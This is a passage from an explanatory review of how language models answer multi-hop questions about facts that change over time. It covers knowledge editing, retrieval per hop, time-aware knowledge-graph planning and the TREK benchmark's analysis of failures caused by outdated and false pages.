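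To test this, the researchers built TKEMQA, a dataset of 2,000 questions split equally between one, two, three and four hops. Each question has exactly one fact from after 2022, too recent to be in GPT-3.5's training data. In 1,166 of the questions, the chain also contains an invented correction. Each entry comes with two single-hop questions about earlier periods, to check whether editing preserves the old facts.

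One entry asks which continent contains the country of citizenship of Taiwan's head of government "after 2023". A real update makes Chen Chien-jen the head of government, and an invented correction makes him a citizen of Algeria, so the gold answer is Africa. The historical questions ask who held the office from 2017 to 2019 and from 2019 to 2023. The gold answer is now out of date because Cho Jung-tai succeeded Chen in May 2024, and the invented fact about Algeria doesn't apply to him.

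A second version of the dataset, TKEMQA-HK, adds the historical facts to the memory. This shows whether a method confuses old facts with new ones. With GPT-3.5 and all edits in memory, the scores in per cent were:

| Method | Current questions, old facts absent | Current questions, old facts stored | Historical questions, old facts absent | Historical questions, old facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
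| MeLLo | 47.5 | 31.5 | 36.6 | 70.8 |
| PokeMQA | 43.8 | 27.4 | 20.3 | 60.7 |
| TEMPLE-MQA | 80.5 | 80.1 | 33.1 | 81.6 |

Storing the old facts helped all three methods answer questions about the past. But MeLLo and PokeMQA scored about 16 points lower on current questions, while TEMPLE-MQA's score barely fell. A search by meaning for Ronaldo's current club can easily return his old one, because a sentence about the old club is nearly as similar to the question as a sentence about the new club. When the memory held only the edits for one question and no old facts, MeLLo scored 82.1% and TEMPLE-MQA 85.5%. TEMPLE-MQA's advantage therefore lies mostly in finding the right fact among many.

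The dataset's questions are easier than the Ronaldo question in some ways. A quarter of the current questions have only one hop, and the questions give explicit dates. Cheng and colleagues didn't test relative or implied dates, because TEMPLE-MQA needs an explicit period. TEMPLE-MQA also applies the same period to every hop, so it can't represent "Who now coaches the club that Ronaldo left in 2022?"

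The published rule for removing facts from the wrong period also seems too strict. It keeps a fact only if

fact start ≥ question start, and fact end ≤ question end

The fact's whole period must therefore lie inside the question's period. This rule would exclude Luís Castro from the answers to a question about December 2023, because he coached Al-Nassr before and after that month. Requiring only that the two periods overlap would keep him. The historical questions in the Taiwan example give the exact years each person's term began and ended, so the problem wouldn't appear in them.

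### Half a million updates

Most of these tests apply no more than a few thousand edits, and many reset the model after each one. Keeping a model current would require adding facts continually without a reset. Thede and colleagues tried this with WikiBigEdit, a set of half a million question-answer pairs.

ROME, a variant called R-ROME, and MEMIT all collapsed within the first few hundred updates. Wikidata supplied about 1,400 usable changes a day in the benchmark's first interval, so these methods failed before getting through one day's changes. This is plausibly because each update slightly disturbs the facts about other subjects, and the disturbances add up. WISE, which stores its updates in separate copies of some weights, lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to its level before any editing.

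Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on the new facts, did better. Thede and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The model learned new facts well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, or about seven weeks of changes. Accuracy then declined, and on chained questions it eventually fell to its starting level or below.

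The researchers got more stable results by merging the newly trained values in the matrices with the earlier ones after each interval. The merged model learned more slowly at first, but it overtook plain fine-tuning after about 100,000 updates and forgot little. It still improved little on chained questions, although it had trained on both facts in every chain. It had seen those facts only as separate questions, which wasn't enough in Balesni and colleagues' experiments either.

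## Searching for the answer to a chained question

A system can look up a changed fact when someone asks about it, instead of changing the model's weights. For single facts, this works far better. Thede and colleagues put WikiBigEdit's updates in a searchable store and added the closest matches to each prompt. The models then answered the updated questions almost perfectly, and still got 79% right when the wording changed. On chained questions, they did little better than before the updates.

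### Why one search often isn't enough

A search program compares a question with a collection of texts and returns the best matches. Some, such as BM25, look for shared words and give rare words more weight. Others turn the question and each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and return the texts whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

Suppose someone asks in December 2023 who coaches the team that Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. His name is the most distinctive part of the question, so BM25 returns pages about him, and at least one of them should name Al-Nassr. The club's own page, which names Luís Castro, shares only common words like "team" and "coach" with the question, so the pages of thousands of other clubs match about as well. Embeddings can match "coach" with "manager", but they don't connect the question to Al-Nassr unless the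 embedding model has learned to associate the club with Ronaldo. One search is enough mainly when a single page contains both facts, as a report on an Al-Nassr match might.

Thede and colleagues' store holds question-answer pairs, and their program fetches the two whose questions are most similar to the one asked. To find out which company makes the product that podcasts are named after, the model needs one pair linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple. The second pair has little in common with the question beyond the idea of a company making something, which many other pairs in the store also share. The program found the first fact for fewer than half of the chained questions, the second for even fewer, and both for only 10%. Thede and colleagues also suspect that retrieval fails because the question doesn't name the middle entity, in this case the iPod.

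Fetching only two pairs makes this a strict test, since one irrelevant result is enough to push out a fact needed for the answer. But fetching more might not have helped much, because even with both facts in the prompt, the models did about as well as one would expect from the first fact alone.

Searching the web causes similar trouble. In Meem and colleagues' test, one search per question raised GPT-3.5's score on single-hop questions from 11.7% to 15.5% but lowered its score on chained questions from 9.3% to 7.6%. The four open models, which had started lower and so had fewer correct answers to lose, gained between 0.2 and 3.6 points on chained questions.

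The prompt helps explain GPT-3.5's loss. It told the models to answer from the retrieved passages, but Meem and colleagues found that the top five passages included the right one for only 19.2% of single-hop questions and 15.4% of chained ones. A model that follows the instruction may fail to give an answer it could have recalled from memory.

These two rates are fairly close, yet GPT-3.5 scored twice as high on the single-hop questions. A passage that names Al-Nassr's coach may not mention Ronaldo, and in that case the model can't identify it as containing the answer.

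TempReason-T5, which other researchers trained specifically on questions about time, shows the same difficulty. Given the Wikipedia page of the person or organisation named in the question, it answered 12.0% of single-hop questions but only 2.3% of chained ones. Ronaldo's page names his club, but finding the coach usually requires the club's page. The model's training on single-hop facts probably also explains part of the difference.

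### Finding a passage and reading it

Tang and colleagues make it possible to estimate how many wrong answers come from the search and how many from the reading, because they also tested their models with the correct sentences already in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the exact-match scores in per cent were:

| What the model received | Evolved, single-hop | Evolved, chained | Stable, single-hop | Stable, chained |
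|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 7.0 | 14.0 | 31.6 | 22.2 |
| Passages from the best search program | 49.0 | 17.9 | 77.9 | 19.4 |
| Correct sentences | 75.2 | 60.3 | 86.9 | 56.4 |

On evolved facts, search multiplied the single-hop score by seven but added only about four points on chained questions, leaving a gap of 31 points between the two. Supplying the correct sentences instead of search results shrank the gap to 15 points, so roughly half of it seems to come from search and half from reading and combining the evidence.

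This split is approximate. The search program supplied 15 passages per question, and irrelevant passages probably misled the model on some questions even though the search had found the right passage. The errors that remain when the model is given the correct sentences include faulty gold answers as well as failures of reasoning.

The search was also easier than most, since the collection held about 15,000 Wikipedia articles, all chosen because they supported some question in the benchmark. When the researchers added 370,000 random articles, the score on evolved chains fell to 14.4%, almost exactly Llama's score without documents. The single-hop score fell less, from 49.0% to 44.3%.

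On stable facts, search lowered the score for chained questions by about three points, much as it had for GPT-3.5. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant passages that keep the model from using what it learned in training.

Improving how a model reads passages can't make up for failing to find them. Further training on question-answer pairs generated from the articles raised Mistral-7B's score on evolved chains from 60.4% to 73.2% when it had the correct sentences, but only from 19.1% to 24.3% when it had to rely on search.

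Search can also supply the old answer. On single-hop questions about evolved facts, search raised Llama's share of outdated answers from 18% to 24%, though it raised the share of correct answers much more. A biography normally mentions a person's former employers as well as the current one, so a passage can be accurate and up to date and still contain the wrong name. Outdated answers fell to 8% when the prompt contained only the correct sentence.

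When Llama checked its own answers to the evolved chains against the correct sentences, its score dropped from 60.3% to 42.7%.

### One search per hop

The obvious remedy is to split the question and search again after each hop, as MeLLo does with its stored edits. For the December 2023 question, the model would proceed like this:

1. It searches for "Cristiano Ronaldo club December 2023".
2. It finds Al-Nassr in the results and writes the name down.
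3. It searches for "Al-Nassr head coach December 2023".
4. It finds Luís Castro in the new results and gives his name as the answer.

The second query contains the club's name, the rare word that was missing from the original question. Both queries also state the date, because "currently" appears on pages from every year.

Tang and colleagues' single-hop scores allow a rough estimate of the gain from searching separately for each hop. Suppose a chain has one evolved fact and one stable fact, and Llama does as well on each search as it does on single-hop questions of that kind. If the two searches succeed independently, Llama should answer 0.49 × 0.78, or about 38%, of such chains correctly. That is about twice the 18% it scored on evolved chains with one search, although some of the benchmark's chains have three hops and would gain less.

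But repeated search makes the first result more important. If the first search returns an article from October 2022, the model records "Manchester United" and then searches for Manchester United's coach in December 2023. The second search correctly returns recent, reliable pages about Erik ten Hag, and their dates make the wrong answer look well supported.

A system should therefore check the bridge entity before using it. Searching for "Ronaldo leaves Manchester United" would bring up reports of his departure in November 2022, and the model could correct the club before searching for the coach. This requires an extra search for each link that might have changed.

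In Meem and colleagues' test, searching in steps did only slightly better than searching once. ReAct, which has the model alternate between reasoning and searching, gave GPT-3.5 a score of 8.8% on the chained questions. Verify-and-Edit, which has the model write out its reasoning and then correct it against search results, gave 8.9%. With each method, GPT-3.5 answered about 40 more of the 3,290 questions correctly than with a single search. Both scores were still below the 9.3% it got without any search, and well below the 16.0% it got by writing out its reasoning from memory.

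Meem and colleagues found that the model often split the questions sensibly, but the search returned facts from the wrong time, which made the later steps go wrong. This happened particularly often with questions about a "previous" team or office. An article from late 2021 correctly names Juventus as Ronaldo's previous club, but by December 2023 his previous club was Manchester United. For such questions, the page has to be recent enough to show the current club and has to list the earlier clubs in order.

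### Planning searches over dated facts

Readers of web pages often have to work out when a statement was true. A knowledge graph with time qualifiers records that period explicitly, so a program can reject facts from the wrong period before passing the rest to the model. Two recent methods combine such a graph with a plan for splitting the question.

The first comes from *Plan of Knowledge* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses GPT-4o to break each question into steps of three kinds: retrieve facts, rank them by time, and reason about the result. A later step can use the answer from an earlier one. One example, from a graph of political events, asks who was the first to investigate China after the French politician Ségolène Royal did. The plan retrieves the date of Royal's investigation, uses it to retrieve everyone who investigated China afterwards, sorts these people by date, and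 picks the first. The first search returns a date here, but the plan would work the same way if it returned a bridge entity, such as Ronaldo's club.

To choose facts, the program combines two scores:

score = 0.2 × similarity in meaning + 0.8 × fit in time

For a question about what happened before a certain date, a fact dated after it gets a time score of −100, which effectively rules it out. Earlier facts score between 0 and 1, and those closer to the date score higher. If the oldest candidate is from ten years before the date, a fact from one year before it scores 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The researchers also trained the search program on deliberately wrong facts, some of which differed from the right one only in the date.

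Qian and colleagues tested the method on Timeline-CronQuestions, a dataset whose three levels of difficulty they equate with one, two and three hops. The scores are the percentage of questions for which the first answer was correct:

| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieved facts | 6.9 | 13.0 | 37.6 |
| One search for a single fact | 70.4 | 9.2 | 0.9 |
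| Plan of Knowledge | 73.7 | 53.9 | 68.3 |

The plan makes little difference on single-hop questions. The simple search's accuracy drops sharply on longer questions, but this comparison overstates the plan's benefit, because a program that fetches one fact can hardly answer a question that needs two.

Three-hop questions were also easier than two-hop ones, which looks odd. The same happened on a second dataset, where the method scored 74.4% on one-hop questions, 45.6% on two-hop and 57.8% on three-hop. When GPT-4o was given no facts, it did best on the three-hop questions, probably because many of them have only a few possible answers and are easy to guess.

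Removing only the plan gives a fairer measure of its value. On MultiTQ, a larger dataset of political events, this lowered the score on questions with several constraints from 40.9% to 22.2%, but the score on simpler questions only from 92.9% to 91.1%. Qian and colleagues found a much smaller effect on questions based on Wikidata. They suggest that a direct search often finds the relevant facts for these questions, and that models already know many of them.

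The second method, EvoReasoner, prepares several plans in case one fails. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Reasoning over Evolving Knowledge Graphs*, estimate the cost of each step in a plan as

cost = (b × n)ʰ

where b is the number of relation types the program could follow, n is the number of entities it could reach through them, and h is the number of hops the step needs. With b = 2 and n = 5, a single step that covers two hops costs 10², or 100. Two steps of one hop each cost 10 + 10, or 20. The formula therefore favours plans that split a chain into short steps, and the program tries the cheapest plans first.

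At each hop, the program writes the candidate facts as sentences with their dates and keeps those most similar to the question. It then multiplies the scores of all the links to get a confidence value for the whole path, so one doubtful link lowers the value of everything after it. If different plans lead to different answers, the program adds up the confidence values for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

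Voting helps when one plan makes a mistake, but not when every plan relies on the same outdated fact, as would happen if the graph had no record of Ronaldo's move to Al-Nassr. So Lin and colleagues pair EvoReasoner with a program that updates the graph from new documents. For facts that naturally change, such as jobs, the program keeps both the old and new values with their dates. In one test, updating the graph raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 18.6% to 37.0%, close to the 38.3% that DeepSeek-V3 scored without a graph. DeepSeek-V3 is more than 80 times as large, and its training data ended seven months later.

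### Chains of new facts

EvoReasoner's scores by hop count come from HybridRAG-Bench, a benchmark released in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, February 2026). To get questions that a model couldn't answer from memory, the team collected research papers that appeared after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs. A program turned these papers into a knowledge graph, and a language model wrote questions from paths through it. The 2,869 questions cover artificial intelligence, governance and bioinformatics.

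The benchmark separates ordinary chains from difficult ones, which pass through entities with many connections. In running-example terms, a chain through a club with one coach would be ordinary, while a chain through a country with thousands of players would be difficult. The table gives the scores for DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, as simple averages of the three subject areas in per cent:

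| Method | Single-hop | Ordinary chains | Difficult chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 32.6 | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| One text search | 48.9 | 38.8 | 24.1 |
| Think-on-Graph 2.0 | 64.2 | 45.6 | 49.1 |
| EvoReasoner | 77.2 | 64.5 | 61.5 |

Plain text search added 16 points on single-hop questions and 11 on ordinary chains, but nothing on difficult chains. PAT-Questions showed the same pattern two years earlier with a much weaker model. Methods that follow links through the graph did far better than text search, and their advantage was greatest on the difficult chains.

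EvoReasoner's lead calls for caution because several people worked on both the method and the benchmark, and because the questions come from paths in the same graph the method searches, so a correct path always exists. Think-on-Graph 2.0, from a different team, also uses the graph and did better than text search in every column, so the evidence for using graphs doesn't depend on EvoReasoner alone. But for real questions, no graph is certain to contain the answer.

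The benchmark doesn't entirely rule out answering from memory either. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered about a quarter of the chained questions without any documents, perhaps because new papers discuss older methods or because some answers are easy to guess. The facts are also new rather than changed. A new paper's results have no earlier version that a search could return by mistake, so the benchmark doesn't test for the kind of error that leads to Manchester United in the Ronaldo question.

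### Search in the strongest recent systems

TREK, the October 2026 project by Hu and colleagues, tests models that can search repeatedly, read the results and decide what to search for next. Of the 144 questions from its three datasets, the 49 from FreshQA are all chained. The scores, in per cent, are for models set to reason at length:

| Model | All questions, no search | All questions, search | FreshQA chains, no search | FreshQA chains, search |
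|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 | 57.1 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 42.9 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 | 44.9 | 71.4 |

Search helped all four models considerably, including on the chained questions, which is a clear change from GPT-3.5. The results don't isolate the effect of an extra hop, because TREK contains no single-hop FreshQA questions for comparison, and the other two datasets differ in difficulty as well as structure. GPT-5.4's 85.7% on the chained questions is 42 correct out of 49, so small differences between models on these questions could be chance.

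The benefit of search also depends heavily on the tool. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own web search, but only 41.0% with Tavily, a commercial search service for AI systems, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Poor search results can therefore make even a strong model from 2026 less accurate. Qwen3.8-27B, which answered fewer questions correctly without search, improved with every tool.

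### Locating the failure

To find out why a search system failed, Hu and colleagues rerun it with different documents. They first check the gold answer and the grading, so that they don't blame a model for the benchmark's mistakes. The rest of the procedure is automatic:

1. The program checks whether the original search found the pages known to contain the answer, or others with the same information. If it didn't, a judging model reads the queries. Queries that asked for the right thing point to a retrieval failure, and queries that didn't point to a query failure.
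2. The tested model answers again with only the correct pages. If it's still wrong, it has misread the evidence, which the researchers call an interpretation failure.
3. If it's right this time, the model answers once more with the correct pages and everything else the original search returned. If it's now wrong, the other pages have misled it, which the researchers call distraction.

Suppose a system answers "Erik ten Hag" to the December 2023 question even though its search results included a report on Castro's appointment and another placing Ronaldo at Al-Nassr. Given only those two reports, it answers "Castro". If adding back an old article about Ronaldo at Manchester United makes it answer "Ten Hag" again, the old article distracted it. If it instead answers "Castro" in both reruns, the original failure did not recur.

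The second and third steps depend on what the first step finds, and any missing pages are filled in, so one wrong answer can have two causes. Human reviewers agreed closely with the program's verdicts on 94 errors.

Among GPT-5.4's reviewed failures, 88.9% involved misreading or distraction, and 27.8% involved a poor query or a missing page. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction by conflicting evidence was more common than misreading, though misreading became more frequent on harder questions. The published percentages and significance tests are consistent with samples of only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, so the exact shares are rough, but the gap between reading and search problems is large enough to take seriously.

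Differences between the systems may explain why the search failed to find the necessary facts more often in the earlier studies. Llama in EvoWiki got only one set of passages, whereas GPT-5.4 can search again if it hasn't found the coach. Hu and colleagues also ran the test on the two best models, which both used a strong search tool. With Tavily or DuckDuckGo, missing pages would probably account for more of the errors.

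### Which documents mislead a model

Search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built a version of the test with fixed documents. The amount of misleading text stays about the same, but its type varies. The models answered directly from the documents, with these scores in per cent:

| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8 | 70.1 |
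| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| With outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| With false pages as well, sources visible | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| With false pages as well, sources hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages alone lowered both models' scores by only about six points. When every misleading page is older than the correct one, a model can succeed by using the newest page. Hu and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks of this kind nearly always allow that shortcut. Increasing the number of outdated pages from five to 20 had no clear effect on GPT-5.4-mini.

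The shortcut fails when a newer page answers a slightly different question. One of the researchers' examples depends on who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year. An outdated page lists two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, as tied with four. A page from 2026 names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists but not among everyone who has received the award. In the Ronaldo question, a recent article about Portugal's national team could have the same effect, because it would name a coach who was coaching Ronaldo, but for the wrong team.

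The false pages were either old articles with a new publication date or copies of correct articles with a name changed. Models relied on visible clues to reject them. When the researchers swapped the web addresses of false and correct pages but kept the text the same, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping the dates of outdated and correct pages lowered it by 7.3 points. This weakness particularly affects chained questions, because a 2022 article republished with a current date could make it appear that Ronaldo still plays for Manchester United.

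Prompting a model to judge each document before answering helped against false pages. With sources visible, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%. It made almost no difference against outdated pages alone. No method brought either model back to the score it got when given only the correct pages. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can judge evidence better than they do without being prompted.

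TREK filtered all of the documents at once. For a chained question, filtering after the first search might work better because it could keep a wrong club out of the second query, but TREK didn't test this. It also didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which is much better than its predecessors at combining facts from memory, though that skill alone wouldn't be enough to choose correctly between two conflicting pages.
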